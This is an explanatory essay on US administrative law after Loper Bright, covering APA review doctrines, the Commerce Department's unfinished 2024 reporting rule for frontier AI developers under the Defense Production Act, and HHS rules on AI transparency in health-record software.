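# The Administrative Procedure Act and federal AI policy after Loper Bright

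## How courts review federal agency action, and what Loper Bright changed

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) governs how US federal agencies make rules and decisions and how courts review them. Congress passed it in 1946, after the New Deal had created many agencies with no common procedure, and its default rules still apply to nearly all federal agencies. An agency must usually publish a proposal and take comments before it issues a binding rule, and people harmed by the rule can usually ask a federal court to set it aside. The U.S. Supreme Court changed one part of that review in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, decided on June 28, 2024. For forty years, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute that it administers, a practice known as Chevron deference after the 1984 case that began it. Judges must now find the statute's best reading themselves.

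Much federal policy on artificial intelligence has come from agencies, which work mostly under statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes. These agencies must find their power in older, general language. In lawsuits over their decisions, courts tend to ask whether they can hear the case, whether the statute gives the agency the power it used, and whether the agency followed the required steps and gave sensible reasons.

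### Rules, orders and the comment process

The APA divides most of what agencies do into rules and orders. A rule sets a general standard for the future, such as a reporting duty for every company in an industry. An order decides a matter for a particular party, such as by granting a license, refusing a permit or fining a firm. The category determines the procedure the agency must follow. Unless another statute requires a hearing, an agency can issue an order with little formal procedure, and the party may receive only a brief statement of the reasons.

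Under section 553 of the Act, a rule that binds the public normally has to go through notice and comment. The agency publishes a notice of the proposed rule in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, with enough detail for the people concerned to see what is at issue. Anyone may then submit written comments, often over 30 or 60 days, though the Act sets no minimum. After considering the comments and preparing answers to the important ones, the agency publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. The Act requires a "concise" statement, but some run to hundreds of pages because a court may strike down a rule if the agency left a serious objection unanswered. The rule usually takes effect at least 30 days later. The final rule can differ from the proposal only in ways a careful reader could have anticipated, a limit lawyers call the logical outgrowth test.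 To go further, the agency has to issue a new proposal.

Several exceptions to Section 553 matter for AI. The comment process does not apply to the extent that a rule involves a military or foreign affairs function, agency management or personnel, or public property, loans, grants, benefits or contracts. The APA therefore lets the government change what it requires of its suppliers without first seeking comment, although a separate procurement law requires comment on many purchasing rules. Another statute exempts most export-control decisions from the APA.

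Guidance is also exempt from notice and comment. Guidance, which the Act calls interpretive rules and general statements of policy, explains how an agency reads the law or plans to use its discretion. An agency can issue or withdraw it in a day, but it binds nobody. If officials enforce it as though it were binding, a court may decide that it was really a rule that required public comment and set it aside because there was no comment period. Some appeals courts used to require comments before an agency could change a settled interpretation. The Supreme Court ended that in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), reasoning that judges may enforce the Act's procedures but may not add to them.

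An agency may also skip the process for good cause, when comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Emergencies are the usual example. Agencies that claim good cause often issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before they consider any comments. All these exceptions excuse an agency only from the comment process. A court can still decide whether the rule is lawful and reasonable, unless another law bars the suit.

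### What a court will hear

Under the APA, a court can review only "final agency action". *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) set a two-part test for finality. The action must complete the agency's decision-making, so a draft or a staff opinion does not count. It must also settle someone's rights or obligations, or carry legal consequences. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) lists press releases, negotiating positions, recommendations to the President, and some guidance as examples of actions that are not final. If an official only pressures a company informally, the company may have nothing to challenge in court.

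The President is not an "agency" under the Act. The Act neither expressly includes nor excludes the President, and the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that this silence was not enough to subject the President to it. Nobody can therefore bring an APA claim against an executive order itself. Challengers wait until a department carries out the order and sue the department, or they argue that the order violates the Constitution. They can also bring an ultra vires claim, which argues that an official acted wholly outside the power the law gives. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) the Court limited these claims to cases where an agency goes entirely beyond its delegated powers and violates "a specific prohibition" in a statute, and barred them for anyone who has another adequate path to review.

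Courts cannot review some agency decisions, even final ones, because the statute gives a judge no standard to apply. A common example is a decision not to enforce a law against somebody. Another is how an agency divides a lump sum that Congress appropriated without conditions. Plaintiffs must also show a concrete injury, and the dispute must continue throughout the lawsuit. If an agency withdraws a rule during a lawsuit, courts often dismiss the case as moot, provided they are satisfied that the agency will not bring the rule back. As a result, many disputes over executive action end without a ruling on whether the action was legal.

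The default deadline for suing the federal government is six years. For decades, most appeals courts counted from the day the agency issued the rule, which helped protect old rules from challenge. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024), issued three days after Loper Bright, the Supreme Court held that the clock starts when the rule first injures the plaintiff. The plaintiff, a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018, was challenging a debit-card rule from 2011. A company founded next year can therefore challenge a rule issued before it existed, and young industries regularly produce new companies. *Corner Post* does not change the shorter deadlines that some statutes set, which may run from the date of the agency's decision.

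### Reasoned decisions

Section 706 of the APA requires courts to "hold unlawful and set aside" agency action that exceeds the agency's statutory power, violates the Constitution, skips a required procedure, or is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". Two other grounds cover action that lacks adequate support in the facts. One applies mainly to decisions made after a formal hearing, and the other applies in the rare case where the court tries the facts anew. A court can also compel an agency to take action it has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed.

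Courts review agencies' policy choices under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Transportation Department had ordered carmakers to install either airbags or automatic seatbelts, then rescinded the order after a change of administration. It explained that manufacturers were going to put automatic belts in 99% of new cars, that owners could easily detach most of those belts permanently, and that the doubtful benefit did not justify a cost of a billion dollars. The Supreme Court found that the department could have required airbags alone if belts did not work, and that it had given no reason for rejecting that option. The justices were unanimous about the airbags but split five to four on whether the department had also dismissed the belts too quickly.

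The opinion listed four failings that normally make a rule arbitrary: the agency relied on factors Congress did not want it to consider, entirely ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or reached a result too implausible to be explained by expertise or an honest difference of view. Judges apply the test to the reasons the agency gave at the time and to the administrative record, meaning the documents it had before it when it decided. Government lawyers cannot supply better reasons later, and courts rarely look behind the stated reasons for a hidden one.

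An agency can lose in court for failing to answer a single comment. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Environmental Protection Agency had rejected the ozone plans of more than 20 states and replaced them with one federal plan. Commenters asked whether the plan's cost calculations would still hold if some states dropped out. The agency did not answer, and five justices blocked the plan for that reason. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, thought the number of states made no difference to the calculations.

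A new president usually wants agencies to change policy, and the law makes this fairly easy. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), which arose when the Federal Communications Commission stopped tolerating isolated swearing on television, the Supreme Court refused to apply a stricter test to a reversal than to a first decision. The agency must show that it knows it is changing position and give good reasons for the new policy, but it need not persuade a judge that the new policy is better than the old one. It must explain itself more fully when its new factual findings contradict its earlier ones or when people have come to rely on the old policy.

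The Department of Homeland Security failed on that second point in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The department had ended a program that protected from deportation some 700,000 people who had come to the country as children. Everyone agreed that it had the power to do so. It lost, five to four, because it had not considered the people who had built their lives around the program, or the option of continuing to protect them from deportation while withdrawing their work permits and benefits. The Court did not consider the better reasons in a later memorandum because the department gave them after it had made its decision. The Court has continued to refine this line of cases. As Wildermuth (2026) points out in *The Brave New World of Administrative Law*, a 2025 ruling on the Food and Drug Administration's handling of flavored vaping products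 gave the doctrine on agency reversals a name.

The durability of an executive action depends on whether it can survive a court challenge and whether it can survive a change of policy or president. Careful reasoning and a full record help mostly in court. They also give some protection against reversal, because a successor has to address the old findings, but a successor who does so can nearly always undo a discretionary policy.

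### From Chevron to Loper Bright

When courts review an agency's reasons for an action, they assume the agency has the legal power to take it. Whether it does depends on the statute, and statutes are often unclear.

*Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) concerned the words "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency had let states treat a whole plant as one source, so a firm could add a polluting machine if it offset the added pollution elsewhere on the site. The Supreme Court upheld the policy using a two-step test. At step one, the judge asked whether Congress had settled the precise question. If so, its answer governed. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge asked at step two whether the agency's reading was permissible. If it was, the judge had to accept it, even when the judge would have read the words differently. The theory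 was that when Congress left a gap, it meant the agency to fill it.

The doctrine let agencies replace one permissible reading of a statute with another when administrations changed. After a 2005 ruling, they could even adopt a reading that an appeals court had rejected, unless the court had found the statute clear.

Loper Bright arose after the National Marine Fisheries Service made herring boat owners pay for the monitors it placed on board. The lower courts ruled for the government under Chevron. The Supreme Court overruled Chevron, 6–3, in an opinion by Chief Justice John Roberts. The opinion starts from section 706, under which the reviewing court must "decide all relevant questions of law". The section requires deference to an agency's policy choices and, in formal proceedings, to its findings of fact, but not to its answers to questions of law. Roberts reasoned that even an unclear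 statute has a best reading, the one a court would reach if no agency were involved, and that finding it is a judge's job. Justice Elena Kagan pointed out in dissent that section 706 does not specify fresh review of legal questions. The majority conceded this but replied that in 1946, when Congress passed the Act, nobody would have thought it needed spelling out.

Loper Bright leaves agencies more discretion than its reputation suggests, because the best reading of a statute is sometimes that Congress gave the agency a choice. Congress may expressly let an agency define a term, as it did when it exempted certain home-care companions from wage law and left the Labor Secretary to define that group. It may also use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The court then determines the limits of the agency's authority and checks that the agency reached a reasoned decision within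 them.

Courts can also still find an agency's view of the law persuasive. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), which the Court endorsed in Loper Bright, the weight they give it depends on how thorough and well reasoned it is and how consistent it is with the agency's earlier positions. Interpretations that date from the statute's early days and have not changed since carry the most weight. Finally, the Court's past decisions upholding particular agency actions under Chevron remain precedent, and a challenger cannot overturn them just by arguing that Chevron was overruled.

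### One phrase, decided several ways

Suppose a 1988 law lets the Transportation Department set safety standards for "automatic control equipment" on commercial trucks but does not define the phrase. Decades later, the department issues a rule that applies the phrase to driving software, which a developer sells by subscription without hardware. The developer sues, arguing that "equipment" means a physical thing.

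Under Chevron, the judge begins with the dictionary and the rest of the law and finds support for both sides. The statute is therefore ambiguous, so the judge moves to step two and considers whether the department's reading is reasonable. It is reasonable to call a program that steers a truck control equipment, so the department wins even if the judge thinks the developer's reading is better. If a new administration decides four years later that only hardware counts, the court will uphold that reading too.

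Under Loper Bright, the same judge has to choose between the two readings. In this example, other sections of the law cover installing, inspecting and replacing the equipment, and set rules for worn parts. The judge concludes that Congress meant devices, and the department loses. If the department had treated control programs as equipment since 1989 and explained why, that record might have decided a close case in its favor under Skidmore. A reading that first appears in the challenged rule carries little weight. Once a court of appeals adopts either reading, it also binds later administrations, and a department that disagrees must go to the Supreme Court or Congress.

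If the statute added the words "as the Secretary defines it by regulation", the judge would still decide how far the defined term can stretch, and might rule that it could never include a driving school. But a definition that includes software and one limited to hardware would both be permissible, and the Secretary would choose between them. The developer could argue only that the department chose badly, for instance by ignoring evidence that its tests do not predict crashes, which is a State Farm argument and much harder to win.

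### Deference on facts and policy

Loper Bright ended courts' deference to agencies on what the law means, but not on factual findings or policy choices. The Supreme Court made that distinction explicit a year later in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The Surface Transportation Board had approved a new railway line in Utah's Uinta Basin after an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages. The federal appeals court in Washington overturned the approval because the study did not adequately cover the oil drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The justices reversed that decision 8–0, although three of them gave narrower reasons.

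Under Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion, courts normally interpret a statute afresh but review deferentially "when an agency exercises discretion granted by a statute" (quoted in Jones Day's *US Supreme Court Instructs Courts to Provide Substantial Deference to Agencies*, 2025). The environmental law at issue requires a "detailed" statement. The judge decides what "detailed" means, but the Board decides which details belong in the study of this particular railway, and the Court ordered "substantial deference" to that decision. Lawyers disagree about how much of this was new. According to Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025), the Court "perhaps clarified, perhaps modified, or perhaps announced entirely new standards" for such cases. Under Chevron, an agency got some deference on both kinds of question. It now gets none on what a statute means and a great deal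 on how it uses its discretion, so much of a lawsuit can depend on which kind of question the judge thinks it is.

*Dodging Chevron's Redux* (Bolinder, 2026) argues that the deferential part of review should be very gentle. Eric Bolinder, a law professor at Liberty University, argued Loper Bright for the fishermen in the appeals court, and he is not defending agency power in general. He argues that judges should give the agency no deference on the meaning of the statute. Once they have found that it acted within its power, they should strike the action down only if it is irrational or unexplained, the product of a "whim", a term borrowed from a 1936 opinion by Justice Benjamin Cardozo. On this view, State Farm stated the right test but misapplied it to the seatbelts, because the department had offered reasons, though thin ones.

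Bolinder relies partly on history, because courts before 1946 used the words "arbitrary or capricious" in this forgiving sense, and partly on studies of how judges behave. Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule counted 64 arbitrary-or-capricious challenges that the Supreme Court decided on the merits between its 1982–83 term and 2016. Agencies lost 13% of them, or 8% after removing the cases that they also lost on the statute. An older study by Cass Sunstein and Thomas Miles found that Democratic appointees were far more likely to uphold liberal agency decisions than conservative ones, and Republican appointees the reverse, which suggests that searching review lets judges' politics influence their decisions.

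The win rate is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers only the few disputes that reach the Supreme Court, and lower courts usually decide whether an agency's rule survives. *State Farm*, *Regents* and *Ohio v. EPA* are also binding as the majorities decided them. Bolinder reconciles *Ohio* with deferential review by reading it as a case in which the agency gave no explanation at all. That reading is fair, but it is little help to an agency that must guess which of several thousand comments a judge will later think it ignored. For anyone drafting a rule, it is safer to assume that the stricter cases apply.

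The first half of the argument has already met resistance. When the companion case to Loper Bright went back to a federal court in Rhode Island, the judge again upheld the monitoring rule in July 2025, this time reasoning that the fisheries statute gives the agency wide discretion because it allows measures that are "necessary and appropriate". Bolinder calls this Chevron's second step under another name. The judge's reading has some support in Loper Bright, which gives "appropriate" as an example of a word that leaves an agency room. But the Supreme Court has not explained how much of such a phrase a judge must define before leaving the rest to the agency. Many statutes that an agency might use for AI contain similar words.

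### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency claiming a power of vast economic or political significance needs clear authorization from Congress, not just the best reading of the statute. The central case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act required the agency to determine the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants, and the agency had relied on those words to shift the country's electricity supply away from coal. The Supreme Court accepted that the words might cover this as a matter of definition, but held that a power of this size needed clearer authorization. A year later, in *Biden v. Nebraska*, the Court applied the same reasoning to an emergency power to "waive or modify" student-aid rules, which the Education Department had used to cancel about $430 billion of debt. The Court has never defined exactly what makes a question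 major.

In the hypothetical truck case, the doctrine probably would not apply to a dispute about driving software, but it would if the department relied on the phrase "automatic control equipment" to license every AI model that might one day run a vehicle.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court considered the major questions doctrine in a challenge to a president's action. President Trump had imposed tariffs on goods from almost every country under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the President "regulate" imports during a declared emergency. Six justices held that the Act gives no power to impose tariffs. All six relied on ordinary statutory interpretation, noting that the Act never mentions tariffs or duties and that nobody could point to another statute in which a power to regulate includes a power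 to tax. Only three of them, Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine. Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Jackson thought it unnecessary.

That split matters for AI policy, much of which the government justifies on national security grounds. Roberts's three-justice opinion rejected any exception to the doctrine for emergency laws or foreign affairs. The three dissenters would have recognized one for foreign affairs, and the other three justices did not need to decide, so there is no majority either way. May and Myers (2026), in *Modern Administrative Law, 2026 Supplement*, write that the tariffs fell to a "reinvigorated" doctrine, but Ronald Levin, in The Regulatory Review's *The Supreme Court's 2025-2026 Regulatory Term* (2026), finds it "more tenuous" than before. The vote count favors Levin, since the parts of the opinion that speak for the Court do not rely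 on the doctrine. The result is still a warning to any official who hopes to draw a sweeping new power from a general verb in an old emergency statute.

### What happens to an unlawful action

When a plaintiff wins under the APA, the court usually cancels the agency action's legal effect for everyone (vacatur) and sends the matter back to the agency (remand). Lower courts sometimes remand without vacatur, leaving a flawed rule in force while the agency fixes it. They typically do this when they expect the fix to succeed and vacatur would cause disruption. The Supreme Court has never ruled on that practice.

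Since 2018 the Justice Department has opposed vacatur, arguing that "set aside" in section 706 means only that the court disregards the rule in the case before it, so other companies would have to bring their own suits. When the government made this case at a 2022 oral argument, Roberts, once an appeals judge in Washington, answered that his old court vacated regulations "five times before breakfast". The Congressional Research Service's *“Set Aside” and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) concludes that the question became more pressing after *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court largely stopped trial judges from issuing injunctions that protect people outside the lawsuit. That decision concerned a different statute and did not settle what the APA allows. Judges have so far continued to set agency actions aside for everyone, and Crowell & Moring's *Another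 Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* (2026) reports an instance from the turn of the year.

An agency's options after losing in court depend on why it lost. If it skipped the comment process, it can go back and hold one. If its reasoning was poor, it can adopt the same policy again with a better explanation, and agencies often do. It has far fewer options if the court rules that the statute does not authorize the policy. Before Loper Bright, an agency could sometimes respond by finding a new ambiguity in the statute. Now it has to ask Congress for the authority, unless a higher court disagrees with the ruling or another statute authorizes the policy.

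## The proposed reporting rule for frontier AI developers, 2023–2025

In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make the developers of the largest AI models report regularly on their work, including the results of safety tests. Commerce proposed a rule to do this in September 2024, but President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order before the department finalized the rule. No company had to file a quarterly report, and no court considered whether the Defense Production Act of 1950, the statute Commerce relied on, allowed the department to require one. The question still matters because a later president who wants such reports without a new act of Congress would probably use the same statute.

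### The order and the proposal

Section 4.2 of President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (2023) directed the Commerce Secretary to require reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or intended to, and from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster. Dual-use foundation models are large general-purpose models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. As legal authority for imposing these duties on private companies, Biden cited the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War so that industry could supply the military.

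On January 26, 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, major developers and computing providers had answered by the time the proposal came out. But a survey binds only the companies that receive it. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024) notes that the existing survey regulations contained no automatic duty to report, so the proposal needed a new section.

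The Bureau of Industry and Security published the proposed rule in the Federal Register on September 11, 2024, and took comments until October 11. The Defense Production Act has its own rulemaking procedure, which replaces the APA's notice and comment with a similar process lasting at least 30 days. Courts would still have reviewed the final rule under the APA.

The rule would have required reports from any American citizen, permanent resident or organization, and from anyone located in the United States, who met one of two thresholds or planned to within six months. The first was a training run of more than 10^26 computational operations. The second was a computing cluster with networking faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26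 operations. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. It planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, for which Biden's order had set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations.

Each quarter, these companies would have emailed BIS a list of the qualifying activities they planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which a company would have had to answer within 30 days, and any follow-up questions within seven. A company that stopped qualifying would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters. The questions would have had to cover training activities and the security around them, who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters produced by training) and how they were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities.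 BIS particularly wanted to know whether a model could help non-state actors obtain biological weapons, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, or replicate itself. A final category covered other information about safety, reliability or national security risks, and BIS could also have asked about subjects outside the list.

The proposal set no safety standard and required no government approval, so a company could report an alarming test result and still release the model. BIS estimated a total burden of 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents, which seems low given that it had not yet written the questions.

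### Whether the Act covers safety reports

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the President obtain information from any person, and require reports and record-keeping, as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforce or administer the Act. This power includes collecting information to study whether American industry can support the national defense, which the Act defines to cover military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. A 2012 executive order had already delegated the survey power to the Commerce Department.

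BIS therefore had to connect safety reports with the national defense. It reasoned that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and cybersecurity software already use AI and will need the most capable models to keep up with foreign competitors. BIS said the government needs to know how many American companies can build these models, in case it has to stimulate production. It also needs to know whether the models are reliable enough for uses in which an accident could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. BIS also argued that the defense industry has to prepare for adversaries who use such models. The first reason would fit any industrial survey. The last fits least well, because a test of whether a model helps an amateur make a pathogen reveals little about what American industry can produce, though it does bear on homeland security.

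*Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock 2024), written for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, gives the fullest defense of the government's reading. Bullock concedes that agencies have mostly used section 705 for single studies of one industry, including a study of AI in 1994. But nothing in the Act requires a survey to end or limits the Act to increasing military production, and presidents of both parties have used it for other purposes, such as sending natural gas to California during the energy crisis of 2000–2001. The gas example does not help much because it involved a different power, which lets the government put some contracts ahead of others. The wording of section 705 is better evidence. Congress let the President act "by regulation" and require people to keep records, and both suit a continuing duty better than a single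 questionnaire. The section also says that the power "includes" industry studies, which implies that they are only one of its uses.

Mehra (2025) makes the opposing case in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. Mehra accepts that the language of section 705 is broad but argues that the words "enforcement or administration" tie it to the Defense Production Act's main purpose of ensuring that critical goods are available. Presidents have used the Act to get pipelines built and ventilators and vaccines made. AI models are not in short supply, and the reports looked to Mehra more like preparation for future regulation. Mehra would require a concrete "nexus" between the reports and defense needs, a test borrowed from a 1996 appeals court decision on presidential orders about government contractors.

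The brief criticizes the executive order, and some passages it quotes, such as those on labeling AI-generated content and on discrimination, come from the order's general aims, not from section 4.2. BIS later justified its proposed rule only on defense grounds. Mehra also thinks the Act would let a president require developers to evaluate their models and train them to counter cyberattacks on defense networks. So the two sides disagree more about how closely the demands must relate to a defense need than about whether the Act can apply to AI developers.

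BIS's open-ended questions weakened its position on that point. Section 705 requires officials to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before using the power, but BIS proposed to ask indefinitely about four subjects and anything else. When it announced the proposal, BIS described the reports as vital for ensuring that AI technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability". A challenger could have quoted that as evidence that BIS meant to regulate a product rather than study an industry.

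### The same rule under Chevron and under Loper Bright

Under Chevron, the government would very likely have won. The Act does not mention AI models or settle whether reports can recur, and its phrase "necessary or appropriate" is broad enough that BIS's reading was at least permissible.

Loper Bright was decided less than eleven weeks before the proposal, so a judge hearing a challenge to the rule would have had to decide independently what "national defense", "industrial base" and "administration" of the Act mean. BIS's view would have carried little extra weight under Skidmore because recurring reports were new. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, considers the decision particularly worrying for agencies that rely on broad terms to meet changing security threats, and cites BIS's use of "national security" as an example.

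The government still had a good chance of defending the rule under Section 705, because Congress expressly left the choice of reports to the President's discretion. After determining the limits of that power, a court would have reviewed decisions such as the computing thresholds and the quarterly schedule only under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard. The questions about computing capacity, security and reliability would probably have survived. The questions about misuse by outsiders and the unlimited final category were at greater risk, and a court could have struck them down while leaving the rest in force.

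Mehra adds that the major questions doctrine might apply, citing the likely cost to developers and the hundreds of AI bills in state legislatures. This is one of the weaker objections, because the rule would have required at most about 15 companies to answer questions. The student-debt and power-plant policies that the Supreme Court rejected under the doctrine were far larger. A license requirement for training large models, based on the same section, would have been much more vulnerable to this objection.

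### What the commenters wanted

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, asked BIS to withdraw the proposal. It argued that the Act is an emergency law, that AI is not an emergency, and that the government was claiming an indefinite power to collect companies' secrets. The first argument is hard to reconcile with the Act, whose aims include meeting defense requirements "during peacetime". Bullock recounts that President George H. W. Bush, after signing a renewal of the Act in 1992, complained that using section 705 in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans". Bush was objecting to a power he assumed the government had. The objection to indefinite collection was stronger.

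The AI companies did not challenge BIS's authority. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of four times, more time to answer, clearer definitions and secure handling of the information. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security and to limit how it used the answers. Bullock concluded that a lawsuit was unlikely, because the plaintiff would probably have to be a company subject to the rule, and the leading companies had already promised to share similar information voluntarily. That forecast was reasonable, but it is weak evidence of whether the rule was legal, and a company that accepts a quarterly email may still sue if the questions become intrusive.

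### How the proposal ended

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day of his inauguration and 101 days after comments on the proposed rule closed. The White House later said in its AI policy plan, reprinted in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

Commerce never issued a final rule. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) shows the proposal still listed in September 2025 at the "Final Rule Stage", a label for rules on which an agency expects to act within a year. The entry was probably left over from the previous administration. It is unclear whether Commerce ever formally withdrew the proposal. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* (2026) does not include it among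 the department's pending, completed or withdrawn rules, but it covers only rules affecting international trade.

The January 2024 survey was therefore the only mandatory reporting under the order. It asked for information once, and the unfinished rule would have required updates to the answers. The law bars the government from publishing the answers unless the President finds that secrecy would harm the national defense, so outsiders have little way to judge what Commerce learned. The Trump administration's June 2026 order on advanced models relies on voluntary cooperation instead, though the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the tasks it sets resemble those in Biden's order.

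Commerce kept its survey power after the order was revoked because that power comes from the Defense Production Act and the 2012 delegation. But most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, records that the Act's powers lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then extended them to September 30, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) does not list section 705 among the exceptions to this expiration, so any reporting rule after that date needs a further renewal. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a House bill that proposed five more years.

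### Why dropping it cost almost nothing

A proposed rule has no legal force and is not final agency action, so an agency can abandon it by doing nothing. Supporters of the reports could not have forced Commerce to finish the rule, because a court can compel only action that the law requires, and the instruction to write this rule came from an executive order that the next president was free to revoke. No company had relied on the rule, unlike the people in *Regents*, who had relied on their protection from deportation.

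Formally withdrawing a proposal carries slightly more risk. In 2004 the federal appeals court in Washington found that the Labor Department had not adequately explained why it withdrew a proposed rule on air quality in mines. Commerce could easily have met that standard by pointing out that the order behind its proposal had been revoked.

A final rule would have been harder to remove. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026) notes that agencies must often go through notice and comment to deregulate, too. Commerce would have needed a new proposal, another comment period and reasons for abandoning its earlier findings about defense. That would have delayed a determined administration by perhaps a year, during which companies would have kept reporting.

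Finishing the rule in late 2024 would also have exposed it to the Congressional Review Act, which lets a new Congress cancel rules from the final months of the previous one by simple majority if the president signs. To avoid this, Commerce would have had to issue the final rule by about mid-August 2024, several weeks before it published the proposal. After a rule is canceled this way, the agency cannot issue a substantially similar one unless Congress authorizes it. Because Commerce never finished the rule, this restriction does not apply, and a later administration can propose the same reporting requirements again if the Defense Production Act is in force.

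## Federal rules on AI in health care

Commerce never finished its reporting rule for AI developers, but the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) finished three protective rules that bear on AI in medicine in 2024, after notice and comment. A federal judge vacated the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rule on laboratory tests in March 2025. HHS has repealed its requirement that software companies disclose how their predictive tools work, effective December 28, 2026. The civil rights rule on the tools doctors use to make decisions is still in force, except for its gender identity protections.

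### What certified software had to disclose

Electronic health record software often includes tools that predict outcomes such as sepsis or a return to the hospital soon after discharge. Doctors who see these predictions usually cannot see how the tool produced them. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs HHS's certification program for this software, tried to change that with a rule known as HTI-1, published on January 9, 2024 (ONC, 2024).

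HTI-1's main disclosure requirements applied to any tool that learns relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, classification or recommendation, such as a sepsis model or a large language model that suggests a diagnosis. Alerts that only apply a published guideline had lighter disclosure requirements. Health record developers were responsible for the tools they supplied as part of their certified products, including those built by other companies. The rule did not cover tools that a hospital bought separately or made itself.

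For each predictive tool, the developer had to give users 31 "source attributes", which people in the industry compared to a nutrition label or a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they covered: the tool's developer and funder, intended use and patients, known risks, training data, validation process, performance, and monitoring plans. Developers also had to analyze and reduce each tool's risks, publish a summary of how they did so, and keep this information up to date. HTI-1 set no minimum accuracy, so a developer could disclose poor results and still have its product certified.

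The legal basis was the certification program that Congress created in 2009. The statute directs the HHS Secretary to adopt certification criteria and defines a qualified electronic health record as one that can provide clinical decision support. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 added conditions for developers to stay in the program. Certification is voluntary, but Medicare pays hospitals less if they do not use certified software. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) puts the program's reach at more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians.

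HTI-1 took effect on March 11, 2024. According to ONC's *Overview and Key Dates* (2024), developers that wanted to keep their certification for a basic health record had until December 31, 2024 to meet the new standard. The duty to maintain the information began on January 1, 2025.

No developer appears to have sued over these provisions. A challenger could have argued that the power to certify that software offers decision support does not include the power to demand the history of every model in it. ONC had a good answer, even under Loper Bright. The statute directs the Secretary to adopt further criteria "as necessary", the kind of flexible wording that leaves an agency a choice, and a company that objected could legally stay out of the program. But the same wording let a later Secretary decide that the disclosures were unnecessary.

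### How ONC repealed the disclosures

ASTP/ONC (2025), as the office was then called, proposed removing these duties on December 29, 2025, just under a year after they began. Its proposed rule, HTI-5, would cut 34 of the program's 60 criteria and revise seven. One of the seven is the decision support criterion, which would lose all its "model card" requirements. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC gave two reasons for the change: nobody had shown that the cards were useful in the clinic, and the White House wanted less regulation of AI.

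ONC could not reverse its policy just by announcing the change. The APA defines rulemaking as "formulating, amending, or repealing a rule", so an agency that adopted a binding rule through notice and comment normally has to use the same process to repeal it. ONC also had to justify the reversal, which meant addressing its finding from less than two years earlier that users needed this information to judge predictive tools.

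The final rule appeared on October 28, 2026. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that ONC removed 14 criteria, revised seven and left 39 unchanged. The rule removes the source attributes, the risk management duties and the duty to maintain them. The Government Accountability Office's report on the rule, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives December 28, 2026 as the general effective date, so the disclosure duties remain law until then.

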